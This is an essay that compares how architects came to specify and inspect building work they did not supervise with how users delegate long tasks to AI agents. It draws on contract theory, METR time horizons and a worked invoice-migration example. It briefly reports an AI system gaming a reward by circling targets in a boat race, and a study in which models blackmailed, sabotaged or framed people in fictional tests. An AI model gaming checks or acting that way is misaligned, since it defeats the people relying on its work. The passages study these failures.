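# Specifying and inspecting work one does not supervise: from building practice to AI agents

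## How designing came apart from building, and why AI agents raise the same problem

In medieval Europe, the person who designed a building usually also directed the people who built it. Those two jobs separated over about four centuries, starting around 1450. An architect in an office decided what the building would be, a builder carried it out under contract, and the two might meet only occasionally. They came to depend on drawings, written descriptions of materials and workmanship (specifications), and inspection. People who give long tasks to AI agents (language models that act through software tools) have run into a similar difficulty, because they say what they want at the start and come back hours or days later to finished work.

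### Masters on site

Franks (1975), in *The relationship between the design, production and financial control functions*, traced who designed, ran and paid for English building work from the Norman Conquest to 1850. Franks concluded that master craftsmen designed almost every building in the country until the first half of the seventeenth century. A master mason was responsible for the stonework and a master carpenter for the timber, and on a large job one of the masters, often a mason, coordinated the others. The client's clerks checked hours and worked out wages, but deferred to the masters on contentious questions. Clients supplied a good deal themselves, and the craftsman agreed to provide all the labour, equipment and materials in only 51 per cent of the contracts from 1300 to 1540 that Franks analysed.

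Someone had to be on site to oversee the workers. Franks quotes a verse from the time about the works at Cardinal Wolsey's college in Oxford. According to the poet, nearly half of the thousand people on the payroll did nothing but play, "for lack of goode overseers".

Instructions on such a site were mostly spoken. *Craftsman to Draftsman* (Carpo, 2013) describes workers who did what an overseer told them in person, though the two sides argued, and who had written contracts when money was at stake. Craftsmen worked within a loosely defined programme and solved problems as they met them. Most drawings showed a client or the public how some part of the building would look. Carpo argues that nobody could have built a Gothic vault from a drawing, because no fourteenth-century drawing could show how to cut a stone in three dimensions, and stonecutters did not learn their craft from scaled drawings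 anyway.

The contracts could be short because so much was already understood. *Contracts and the Evolution of Architectural Practice* (Spencer, Norwood and Wickersham), a discussion between two historians and a practising lawyer, makes this point about early building contracts in general. They look naive today, but they relied on unwritten obligations that both sides knew and that bound them just as firmly. Even in the early nineteenth century, American architects would ask for work in a "workmanlike manner" without specifying further, because everyone on the site knew this meant the way everyone else did it.

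### Alberti's rule

Leon Battista Alberti, an Italian humanist, proposed a different arrangement in his treatise *On Building*, which he composed around 1452. The architect conceives the building and sets it out in drawings and models, and other people build it. Carpo explains that under this arrangement, the finished building counts as the architect's own work only if the drawings specify all of it and the builders add nothing. No set of drawings has ever fully met that standard.

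Alberti knew that his scheme depended on drawings that builders could read and would obey, so he told architects to use scaled plans, elevations and side views. The geometry needed to define those views exactly did not yet exist. He also learned from bad experience that no builders of his day would work from the drawings of an absent designer. Carpo attributes this as much to habit as to technique, since workers at the end of the Middle Ages were used to taking orders from someone standing in front of them. The techniques and customs that Alberti's scheme required took a few centuries to develop.

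So the idea dates from 1452, though perhaps not all of it, since Carpo makes an exception for Greek and Roman masons, who copied some repeated shapes from full-size templates. To date the practice, one has to look at who hired whom, and on what terms.

### How English builders became contractors

In a 1681 letter to the Bishop of Oxford, Christopher Wren described three ways to pay for building work. A client could hire craftsmen by the day, pay by measure at agreed prices for each quantity of finished work, or agree on one sum for the whole job beforehand, which was called building "by the great". According to de Valence's *A Short History of Building Procurement*, Wren preferred measure, although good measurers were hard to find. Craftsmen who had misjudged a lump sum tended to skimp on the work to save themselves. Roger Pratt, an architect of the same period, complained that workers paid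 by the day were in no hurry to finish.

By then some designers had never worked in a building trade. Franks places the first of them in the third quarter of the seventeenth century and attributes their arrival to fashion, because clients wanted Greek and Roman styles that English craftsmen had not learned but that geometers like Wren and Robert Hooke could supply. After the Great Fire of London in 1666, rebuilding needed more workers than the city had, so new legislation let in craftsmen from outside, and the guilds, which had regulated wages and quality, lost most of their remaining control.

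A client who bargained separately with each trade still had to coordinate them all, whereas a general contractor took on every trade at once. Small jobs of this kind go back to the early fourteenth century, and de Valence mentions a jail at York in 1377 with a single contractor and a fixed price. The scale was new in the late eighteenth century. Franks counted the army barracks in the records of an enquiry that reported in 1807. Outside Scotland, single builders or simple partnerships had taken 215 projects, against 16 that went to two or more separate tradesmen, and about one contractor in eighteen held 42 per cent of the contracts. Alexander Copland, one of the biggest, took possession of a site at Weymouth on 8 August 1798 and had troops living on it by the 28th.

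The barrack figures cast doubt on the common claim that Thomas Cubitt was the first general contractor, but he did go further than most of his predecessors. Early in his career he suffered delays with independent master craftsmen, so he set up a London firm that directly employed all the craftsmen and labourers it needed, along with staff to estimate costs and control the work.

Price competition completed the separation of designing from building. By Franks's rough estimate, about 70 per cent of projects in 1750 ran on measured prices and 30 per cent on a lump sum, and by 1850 the balance had completely reversed. Many clients were now companies or public bodies that answered to shareholders or voters, and they wanted to know the cost before they began. But several builders can only bid for the same building if somebody has first described it to them all. The architect John Nash told a parliamentary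 enquiry in 1828 that before agreeing a lump sum an architect had to write down everything that could possibly occur. Anything the architect left out, he said, "will come in the shape of a bill afterwards".

Cooney, in *Innovation and Contracts in the Postwar British Building Industry*, calls the result the "traditional system": the architect designs, the lowest bidder builds at a fixed price, and the architect supervises. This sequence separated the designer from the builder. The architect finished the design before anyone knew who would build it. The builder won the job on price and, because that price was fixed, kept the difference whenever the work cost less than the architect had in mind.

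Professional pride widened the gap. Between 1775 and 1850, on Franks's figures, the share of English architects who also worked as contractors fell from about 60 per cent to under 10. When a barrister took the architect Daniel Alexander for a builder in 1817, Alexander replied that the architect "supplies the mind" and that "The builder is merely the machine". (He was answering a hostile question, and plenty of builders of the time would have put it differently.)

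In the United States, the paperwork grew quickly once general contractors arrived. Spencer and colleagues describe H. H. Richardson's office issuing ten pages of specifications around 1885 for a project the size of a Harvard teaching building. By 1900, general contracting was the normal way to put up a large building in most American cities, and contractors who had to commit to a price and a date wanted far more detail.

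The change was slow, and in some places it reversed. At Lewes in Sussex, one builder contracted to build the main structure of the local court's House of Correction, which was built between 1788 and 1791, for a fixed sum. For the same court's Sessions House, begun seventeen years later, the clerk bought the materials himself and paid craftsmen by measure for their labour alone. Work on Scottish barracks went almost entirely to separate tradesmen at a time when work on English ones did not. One factory owner of the period used neither an architect nor a contractor, because he knew exactly what he wanted and could direct the workmen himself from simple sketches.

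The separation never became complete. "Architect and Builder" was still a fairly common description of a British business in 1938, according to Cooney, and by 1985 contracts for one firm to both design and build probably covered about 15 per cent of new non-housing construction in Britain.

Franks describes a Cambridge contract of 1669 that already contained the tools absent designers would rely on. Robert Minchin, a carpenter from Oxfordshire, agreed to build the Bishop's Hostel at Trinity College and take responsibility for all the trades. The contract included a drawing and specified well-burned bricks, mortar of lime and sand, and sound oak. The college, or anyone it appointed, could inspect the work at any time and notify Minchin of any default.

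When designing and building are separate jobs, the designer has to tell the builder what to build and find out whether it was built that way. Drawings show shape and position, and a written specification covers what drawings cannot show, such as how good the bricks must be. Because the designer is not there to watch the work, someone has to inspect it, either the architect on a visit or a clerk of works who stays on the site.

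### Agents, harnesses and long tasks

The user of an AI agent is in much the same position as the architect. At the centre of the agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and can only produce more text. A second program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. It gives the model a set of tools (open this file, run that program, query a database), runs whichever tool the model calls, and returns the result as text. It also keeps a record and controls when the model runs again and when it stops. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) calls this cycle by its usual name, the agentic loop, in which an agent with a goal repeatedly picks an action and executes it.

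The choice of harness affects how well a model does its work. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) tested models on 138 realistic tasks and found that commercial models did better in their own makers' harnesses, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Anthropic's. The tasks made up 32 scenarios, each of which took, on average, 90 tool calls, a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and hours of running time.

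A long-horizon task is one that an agent carries out over hours or days without step-by-step direction. Some of these tasks are long mainly because the agent has to wait. Prakash describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer, waits two days for a manager to approve the price and then three weeks for the goods, and is active only in short bursts. Other tasks keep the agent busy from start to finish, and for those it matters how large a job an agent can complete alone.

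The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's "50% time horizon" as the time people need for software tasks that an AI completes with 50 per cent probability. The AI itself may take much less time, or more. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

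METR updated the measurement in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal credits the news site The Information for the figures.

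A 50 per cent success rate is little reassurance to someone who plans to leave the work unsupervised, because half the attempts at the horizon fail and the user cannot tell from the rate which ones. Agents also do much worse in ordinary work than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), announced in September that its system could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the company's internal data from the autumn, which Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finished only 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Using a stricter success rate of 80 per cent, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those measured inside OpenAI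 and 41 times those measured inside Google.

The tasks probably account for part of that gap. Faisal notes that the same models that can do a week's work when the answer can be checked still fall short of people when the work calls for judgement. If so, how much an agent can do alone depends partly on how well its user can say what a right answer would be.

The comparison with building has limits. An architect could not see the work because it was miles away. An agent's user has the harness's record of every step and could in principle read it all, but a million tokens of plain English is something like 700,000 words. Reading that would take about a working week, though the run may have lasted only an afternoon. Wren's explanation for skimping does not apply to an agent, because it has no thin profit to protect, but it can still satisfy a check without doing what the check was for. A medieval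 mason also knew local practice, while an agent has general knowledge of a trade from its training and knows about a particular firm only what it can find in the files or what the user has mentioned.

In a hypothetical case, a company is replacing its old billing program, and an accounts employee sets an AI agent to move 240,000 invoices into the new one. The harness lets the agent read the old database, write to the new one and run programs it has written. Over three days and thousands of steps, the agent writes a conversion program, tries it on a few hundred invoices, reads the errors, changes the program and tries again. The employee then has one working day to check the result before the company starts billing from it.

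Eight hours spread over 240,000 invoices is about an eighth of a second for each. At a minute each, the check would take 500 working days. The user also knows things that aren't in the database. For example, some customers might appear twice in the old records under slightly different names, and the accounts department knows which pairs are one firm and which are a father and son who trade separately. If the agent asked, the user could answer in ten seconds. But the agent reaches those records at two in the morning on the second day, when nobody is there to ask, so it has to decide by itself whether to merge them.

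## Deciding how much to settle before work begins

Alberti wanted the architect's drawings to contain the whole building. In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman distinguished arts whose artists make their own works from arts whose artists write instructions for others to perform. Players must be able to follow a composer's score even after the composer is dead, so its signs must mean the same thing to every player. Architects use drawings in roughly this way, but Goodman doubted that any drawings could contain a whole building, because he thought modern buildings were too complex to build entirely from notation.

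Carpo, who reports the remark in *Craftsman to Draftsman*, adds that if a building must be a faithful copy of its drawings, the drawings have to specify every detail. No architect would attempt that, so the drawings must stop somewhere, and somebody still has to choose the door knobs and the colour of the carpets. A designer could argue that changing the glass in a glass facade makes it a different building, yet no drawing can show the qualities of a particular make of tempered glass. Mies van der Rohe, with a supportive patron, got unusually close to full control at the Seagram Building. Most architects keep what control they have by arguing and haggling until the job ends, which Alberti's scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

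Every designer leaves something open. How much they should leave open depends on what happens when a builder reaches a point that the documents don't cover.

### What filled the gaps for human builders

Economists and lawyers study the same problem as incomplete contracting. A complete contract would state what each party must do, and what they get for it, in every circumstance that could arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons people almost never write one. Nobody can foresee everything, and drafting terms for unlikely events often costs more than it saves. Some conditions are hard to describe unambiguously or to prove to a court. Sometimes the parties leave a point open because they expect to know more later. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since neither side means it to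 hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn up rotten.

Contracts between people work anyway, because much of each agreement is unwritten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room and mentions nothing else. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it. Breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or getting a bad reputation, and the worker might also feel ashamed. Lawyers call such an obligation an implied term. Both sides know about it when they sign, so the written contract can be short.

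The building trades relied on the same kind of understanding when architects asked only for work in a "workmanlike manner". Modern American builders get some of the same benefit from standard contracts published by the American Institute of Architects and the Associated General Contractors. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003) point out in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* that the trade understands the main clauses. Courts have also issued many rulings on what those clauses mean.

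Owners also relied on a contractor's reputation to make up for gaps in the documents. In the Northern California building contracts that Bajari and colleagues studied, owners who negotiated with a contractor instead of inviting bids tended to pick larger and more experienced firms. A textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *Construction Pricing and Contracting*, advises that an owner with a tight deadline and a trusted contractor can start building before the detailed plans are complete. But the owner then needs staff who know enough to judge the contractor's proposals and monitor the work, so trust reduces the need for documents more than the need for inspection.

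### When a detailed contract pays

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, built an economic model of this choice based on the facts of private construction. In the model, the buyer decides how complete to make the design and whether to pay a fixed price or "cost-plus" (the contractor's costs plus a fee).

Bajari and colleagues give a simplified version. The buyer writes down a share τ of the necessary instructions, and τ is also the probability that the design covers whatever happens on site. Writing these instructions costs d(τ, T), where T is the project's complexity. This cost rises with both τ and T, and each further step towards completeness costs more on a complex project than on a simple one.

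Building costs c(fixed) under a fixed price and c(plus) under cost-plus. The fixed-price figure is lower because the contractor keeps any savings. If the design covers events, the buyer gets a building worth v. If it doesn't, the parties have to agree on changes, and the building is worth v(fixed) or v(plus). Here the fixed-price figure is again the lower one, this time to the buyer's disadvantage, because renegotiating a fixed price involves more haggling. For a given design, it follows that a fixed price is better when

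c(plus) − c(fixed) > (1 − τ) × (v(plus) − v(fixed)).

The left side is what the contractor's incentive saves, and the right side is the expected loss from haggling. Suppose a fixed price saves $100,000 on construction, and a gap in the design does $500,000 more harm under a fixed price than under cost-plus. The fixed price is then better as long as the chance of a gap is below one in five. On a plain warehouse, the buyer can cheaply produce a design detailed enough to meet that condition. On a complicated project, that much detail may cost too much, in which case the buyer does better to design less, pay the contractor's costs and adapt along the way. *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2000), a working-paper version, adds that as products get more complex, buyers do better to make them in-house.

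Owners do seem to behave like this when they are free to choose. Between 1995 and 2000, private owners in Northern California negotiated 44 per cent of their non-residential building projects and put only 18 per cent out to open bidding, and they were more likely to negotiate the complex ones. Public bodies, whose rules strongly favour bidding, used it for 97 per cent. These figures cover only owners' choices, so they can't establish that the private owners got better buildings. Gaps in contracts are expensive. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, put the cost of adapting highway paving contracts at about a tenth of the winning bid. For major projects, Makovšek and Bridge, in *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, regard the effects of contracts with strong incentives for certainty about time and cost as still unsettled.

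The user of an AI agent has something close to a cost-plus contract, because the user pays for the computing and the agent will redo work without asking for more money. Going by the theory alone, such a user should write very little in advance.

The theory assumes, however, that somebody notices the gap. A contractor on a fixed price has good reason to, because extra work means extra pay (these were the charges John Nash warned Parliament about). An agent doesn't bill for extra work, so it lacks that reason. If a user asks for a program that encrypts passwords but doesn't say how, the model will fill the gap itself, as *The Next Turn of the Spiral* (2026) observes. It will choose an algorithm and a way of managing the keys from patterns in its training data, which includes many insecure examples from tutorials. The user gets a finished program that may not show there was a choice to make.

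### AI objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied contract theory to a different kind of AI, systems trained by reinforcement learning. A designer writes a reward function that scores what the system does, and the system learns to get a high score. OpenAI once rewarded such a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. It learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. Similarly, a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore a vase in its way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that errors like these are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete.

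The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that paying for results that are easy to measure can draw effort away from results that aren't, as when a teacher on performance pay drills pupils for the test. It can then be better to leave the measurable result out of the contract. The same caution applies, for example, to a user who wants to set an agent a precise target for speed but can't think of one for handling odd records carefully.

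A fixed list of norms won't solve the problem either, because breaking the vase might be right if the boxes contain equipment that injured people urgently need, and wrong again if those people hold the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjectured that any robust solution would need AI that can consult norms outside its instructions, as a human worker does.

That was in 2018. An agent built on a current language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, would very probably steer around the vase without being told. General background is now much less of a problem, but the agent still lacks local knowledge, such as which two customers in the billing records are father and son.

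### A rule for settling one point

Bajari and Tadelis put a price on the design as a whole, but a user writing instructions has to decide about one point at a time. The following rule is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that settling a point in advance costs the user w hours, including the time it takes to find out the answer. If the user leaves it open, the builder or agent guesses wrong with probability q. When somebody sees the error, redoing the work costs k hours. A share m of errors goes unseen, and each of those does damage worth L hours. The user should settle the point if

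w < q[(1 − m)k + mL].

In the table, settling the point always costs two hours and a guess is wrong three times in ten.

| Situation | k | m | L | Expected cost of leaving it open | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive to redo, all errors seen | 40 | 0 | any | 12 hours | Settle it |
| Cheap to redo, all errors seen | 1 | 0 | any | 0.3 hours | Leave it open |
| Cheap to redo, one error in ten unseen | 1 | 0.1 | 200 | 6.27 hours | Settle it |

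When rework is easy, it is better to start work without settling the point, unless a small share of errors would go unseen. With k at 1 and L at 200, settling the point first is worthwhile once about 3 per cent of errors go unseen.

Custom, training and reputation all work by reducing q. If the builder knows the trade well enough to guess wrong only one time in twenty, the expected loss in the bottom row drops from 6.27 hours to about one, and the designer can leave the point unspecified.

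An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly similarly defines the right amount of detail in an agent's specification as the amount that minimizes the total effort of writing and correcting. It puts that amount fairly high for data transformations, which are easy to constrain and test, and lower for exploratory work, where too much detail removes the flexibility that makes an agent useful. It also describes problems not included in w. Models get less reliable as their input grows, and an agent that finds an old plan and a new one in the same folder may try to follow both.

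A more basic limit is that nobody can apply the rule to a point they haven't thought of. The O'Reilly article suggests asking one agent to draft the smallest workable specification, with its assumptions and open questions, and a second agent to look for ways to meet the wording but miss the intent. That should turn up most of the questions an intelligent outsider would ask, but it may miss those that only the accounts department would think of.

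### Two decisions about the invoices

In the invoice example, the user could deal with duplicate customers by adding one line that tells the agent to keep the accounts separate and list any pairs that look like the same customer. Suppose this takes a quarter of an hour. Suppose also that without the line, the agent merges accounts wrongly with probability 0.3, and that fixing the mistake takes an hour if somebody spots it in time. Perhaps half of these errors would go unnoticed, because merging two accounts changes neither the number of invoices nor the total owed, which are the first things anyone would check. The son would then get his father's bills, and the calls and corrections would take 40 hours. The expected time lost by omitting the line is 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 40), or 6.15 hours, compared with a quarter of an hour to write it.

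By contrast, the layout of the new invoices isn't worth settling in advance. Accounts and sales might need three hours to agree on where the due date should go. Even if the agent has a 50% chance of putting it somewhere they dislike, they will see it on the first invoice they open, and the user can change the template in half an hour. Leaving it open therefore takes an expected quarter of an hour.

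Both sums hold only until the company starts billing from the new program. After that, any error reaches customers, and k has to include writing to them.

### If rebuilding is cheap, why plan?

Robert Martin, a programmer since the late 1960s who wrote a well-known book on clean code, thinks detailed plans for agents are mostly a waste. In *The $1 House Still Needs a Site Survey*, Reehals (2026) recounts an interview in which Martin asked people to imagine a house where every change costs a dollar, even moving the foundation. Nobody would pay an architect thousands of dollars to perfect its plan. People would have the house built, walk through it, and move the stairs if they were in the wrong place. Martin had tried heavy specification with agents several times, most recently in the week of the interview. He said that each time the agents went wrong on something the plan didn't cover, and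 he had to stop them, rewrite the plan and start again.

Kent Beck, another veteran programmer, makes a related complaint in a passage quoted in *Fragments* (2026). He finds it bizarre to write the whole specification first, because doing so assumes that nobody will learn anything during the work that would change it. Some advocates of specifications accept this. Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, calls software specifications "invariably incomplete" and wants people to keep revising them as the work goes on. (Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which makes a tool for this way of working.) But Brooker also reports that the largest gains in speed come where agents can run alone for long periods, and that a clear specification makes this possible. A user who leaves an agent alone for three days has few chances to revise its specification during that time.

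Martin's house is the middle row of the table. With k at 1 and every error in plain view, he is right, and most points aren't worth two hours of anyone's time. But either condition may fail. Willison (2026) notes in *Writing code is cheap now* that new code now costs almost nothing but good code is still significantly more expensive, so k may be higher than it looks. Other errors may also be harder to spot than a misplaced staircase, which is about as visible as an error can be.

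According to *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), Martin no longer reads any of the code his agents write and instead puts the agents under extreme constraints. Reehals describes some of these. One file fixes which parts of a program may depend on which others, and a checker enforces it. Mutation testing plants small faults in the program to find out whether its tests catch them. The agents have to keep working until every check passes. So Martin still settles some things very firmly in advance. He throws the specifications away but keeps the constraints, which reduce m for the faults they cover.

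They don't help with other kinds of error. Reehals agrees with Martin about the floor plan but points out that an architect also surveys the site. Before anyone places a wall, somebody has to know whether the plot floods and whether anyone in the family uses a wheelchair, and a contractor who charges a dollar a change doesn't make those facts easier to find out. A house on a floodplain can pass every check on its construction. Its owners discover the mistake when it floods, so m is close to 1 and L is very large.

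The reply succeeds, and Martin could easily accept it, since a survey can be short. Reehals's example for software is a single paragraph: the system will serve millions of users in several regions, hold regulated financial data, and keep taking payments while one region is down. For the invoices, the survey might cover which customers are related, whether the old invoice numbers must be kept for the auditors, and the date billing starts. None of this specifies how the agent should write the conversion program.

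### Is the agent a builder at all?

So far the agent has stood in for the builder. That comparison is wrong for software if, as *What Is Software Design?* (Reeves, 1992) argues, writing, testing and debugging code are all design. In other kinds of engineering, a design is complete when a separate manufacturing team can make the product from the documents without further help from the designers. Reeves concluded that source code is the only software document that passes this test. Building is then the compiler's job of turning source code into something a computer can run, and it costs almost nothing. Reeves supported this with the amount of rewriting that programmers do. No other modern industry would accept a rework rate of over 100 per cent in manufacturing, he argued, but people expect to revise a design.

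If Reeves is right, an agent that writes a program is doing the architect's job, and the user is only the client. Gabriella Gonzalez makes a similar argument in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), against people who hope to write specifications and never touch code. OpenAI had published a program called Symphony, which coordinates coding agents, along with a specification from which any coding agent was supposed to be able to rebuild it. Gonzalez found that the specification was already a sixth as long as the program and full of database fields, formulas and passages of near-code. But when Gonzalez had Anthropic's agent Claude Code use it to build Symphony in the programming language Haskell, the result had several bugs, and after those were fixed, it ran but made no progress on a request to create an empty repository. This was a single trial in a less common language, and models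 have improved since March, but it shows that a user can supply a lot of detail and still not get a working program.

*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* responds to Gonzalez's title by treating a specification as a description of a set of acceptable programs, of which the code is one. Someone who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres has left open whether it multiplies by 1.6 or 1.609. If they would be happy with either, the request was sufficient, though far from complete. On this view, the user has to rule out the programs they would reject but doesn't have to design the program.

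Reeves's objection does undermine one comparison, between an agent and the contractor of 1850, who priced another man's drawings and built what they showed. An agent is closer to the medieval master, who designed as he built and solved problems as he met them. But the agent's user is away while it works, whereas a medieval client had clerks on the site. The absence of the designer caused difficulty because someone who didn't know everything the client knew made decisions out of sight. That difficulty is the same whether one calls those decisions design or construction.

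The code is also not always what the user wants. In the invoice example, Reeves would count the conversion program as the design and running it as the construction. But the company wants 240,000 correct records, and a program that runs without errors can still merge the father's records with the son's.

### What people write for a colleague and for an AI

A client who hired a master mason could ask about his training and his earlier buildings. People who delegate to AI seem to feel that they lack this assurance. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals from one institution, all experienced AI users, to describe a months-long project to a new team member. Each had 20 minutes to write a version for a human colleague and another 20 to write one for an AI. The versions for the AI averaged 346 words and those for the colleague 175, although lengths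 varied considerably from person to person.

The content differed as well. Participants gave colleagues goals, reasons to care about the project and open questions, while they gave the AI templates to fill in, lists of approved sources and conditions under which it must stop and report. One participant, who was planning a home renovation, told the AI to consult the city's planning department. He said he wouldn't have told a person to do this, because he wouldn't have hired anyone who didn't know to go there. Another worried that an AI told to "use a database" would install a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple.

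These writers evidently believed that q was higher for an AI. The study measured that belief but not its accuracy, because no human or AI carried out any of the projects. The participants were also thinking of models from 2025. Distrust probably doesn't explain all of the extra length. Participants felt they had to edit their thoughts for a busy colleague, whereas an AI would read whatever they gave it without being, as one participant put it, "overwhelmed or insulted". Unedited text takes less effort to write, so w was lower too.

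Petridis and colleagues suspect that loose instructions may be enough for an AI when the task is easy to verify, such as reformatting a large dataset, where errors show immediately. Most of the invoice job is easy to verify, but the merged customers are not. This is a reason to decide separately for each point how tightly to instruct an agent, even within one routine task.

The participants wanted an AI that would question the plan with them before starting. Petridis and colleagues propose, among other things, a test run, in which the AI completes a miniature version of the whole project. The user then only has to recognise problems, which is easier than imagining them. The researchers have not built or tested this. A test run on a few hundred of the invoices would quickly expose a wrong date format, but it could easily include no father and son.

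### Can training replace custom and character?

AI companies do try to give their models something like a good upbringing. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document it uses in training that describes how Claude should act. It replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic hopes that a model that has learned the reasons will act well in situations the document doesn't cover, as a client hopes a well-trained mason will when the instructions run out.

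*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Its experiments mainly used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22 per cent of them. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to do wrong in very similar situations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with a larger set of these examples it fell to about 1 per cent.

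They then tried conversations quite unlike the test, in which a person has an ethical problem and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These worked as well as the larger set of test-like examples, using about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also behaved better on a separate, broader audit. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

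So reasons carried over better than examples of correct behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A user has no easy way to tell whether a particular three-day task resembles anything in a model's training.

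Character was also only part of what helped human builders fill the gaps. The worker who walked around the vase had a job and a reputation to lose. An agent has neither, though the company that makes it has a reputation. Training a model in ethics won't teach it which of a firm's customers are related.

Such training might make an agent more likely to notice that it doesn't know whether to merge the two accounts, leave them alone, and put the question where the user will find it. That would be very useful at two in the morning. But Kutasov and colleagues tested for blackmail and sabotage, and an agent could pass all of those tests and still merge the accounts in good faith. For now, the user should write the line about duplicate customers, which takes about fifteen minutes.

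## Showing what is wanted: drawings, templates and reference models

A designer has to show a shape like the moulding around a church window, either by drawing it or by handing over an example, because nobody could describe it in words well enough for a mason to cut it, however long they took. Words are enough for a rule about duplicate customers, which a user can write in fifteen minutes.

### Templates and scale drawings

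The most direct way to show a mason the shape he must cut is a template, a thin board or sheet of metal cut to the full-size outline of the moulding. He lays it against the end of the block, scratches around it and cuts to the line. He doesn't have to read a scale or know what the building will look like. Twenty masons with copies of the same template will cut stones that fit together. According to *Craftsman to Draftsman*, the Greek and Roman masons who worked from templates also copied full-size three-dimensional mock-ups.

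But a template gives only the outline of one kind of stone. It doesn't show where the stone goes, and a template for a whole facade would be as big as the facade. A scale drawing solves this by shrinking everything in the same ratio. At an eighth of an inch to the foot, or 1:96, a 60-foot front takes up seven and a half inches of paper.

A perspective picture is unsuitable for building from, because the far end of a wall comes out shorter than the near end, and a builder can't easily tell how much of the difference is real. The plan, elevation and side view that Alberti recommended avoid this problem. Each shows the building from straight in front of one face, or from straight above, and ignores depth. This method is now called orthographic projection. Lines parallel to the paper keep their true proportions, but each view lacks one dimension, so a plan doesn't show heights and an elevation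 doesn't show how far back anything is.

Builders therefore had to combine the views, which was difficult for sloping or curved parts. Albrecht Dürer published an early version of the technique in 1525. In the 1760s Gaspard Monge, at the military engineering school in Mézières, developed it into a general procedure called descriptive geometry, which remained a French military secret until 1794. Marc Brunel, an engineer who had left France, probably helped bring it to England with his 1799 drawings of machines for making ships' pulley blocks.

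A pyramid-shaped roof, 6 metres square at the base and 4 metres high, appears in plan as a square with two diagonals and in front elevation as a triangle. Let x be the distance along the front, y the distance back and z the height, measured from the front left corner. The plan gives x and y for each point and the elevation gives x and z, so together they fix its position in space. The peak is at x = 3, y = 3 on the plan and at x = 3, z = 4 on the elevation. Because both views show x, they can also be checked against each other. If the elevation put the peak 3.2 metres from the left, at least one of the views would be wrong.

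Suppose a carpenter needs the length of a hip rafter, the timber that runs from a corner up to the peak. Neither view shows its true length, because the rafter isn't parallel to either sheet. It measures √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 metres on the plan and √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres on the elevation, but its true length is √(3² + 3² + 4²) = 5.83 metres. A carpenter who measured it on the elevation would cut it 83 centimetres short. A draughtsman can find the true length by descriptive geometry, using compasses and a ruler. The draughtsman swings the rafter around on the plan until it is parallel to the front, then redraws it on the elevation, where the carpenter can measure it as the long side of a right-angled triangle with a base of 4.24 metres and a height of 4 metres.

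Two views determine the position of every point if the reader can match the points in one view with those in the other, but they don't always determine the shape of a solid. A cube, a wedge and a drum lying on its side can all look square both from above and from the front, so the reader needs a side view to tell them apart.

### Keeping distant workshops consistent

Engineers used drawings to control people who worked somewhere else. Robertson (2015), in *Delineating a Rational Profession*, explains that British machine drawings of the early nineteenth century had contractual status, since they set out what the client would get. Draughtsmen therefore wanted permanent marks that could be read in only one way, such as lines of uniform width, and they expected even the most junior apprentice to be able to copy them exactly. The drawings specified the result and left the method to the workshop.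 A ruled line, for example, required a straight edge, which was hard to make. Workers usually shaped three flat surfaces by eye, tested them against one another and filed away the bumps.

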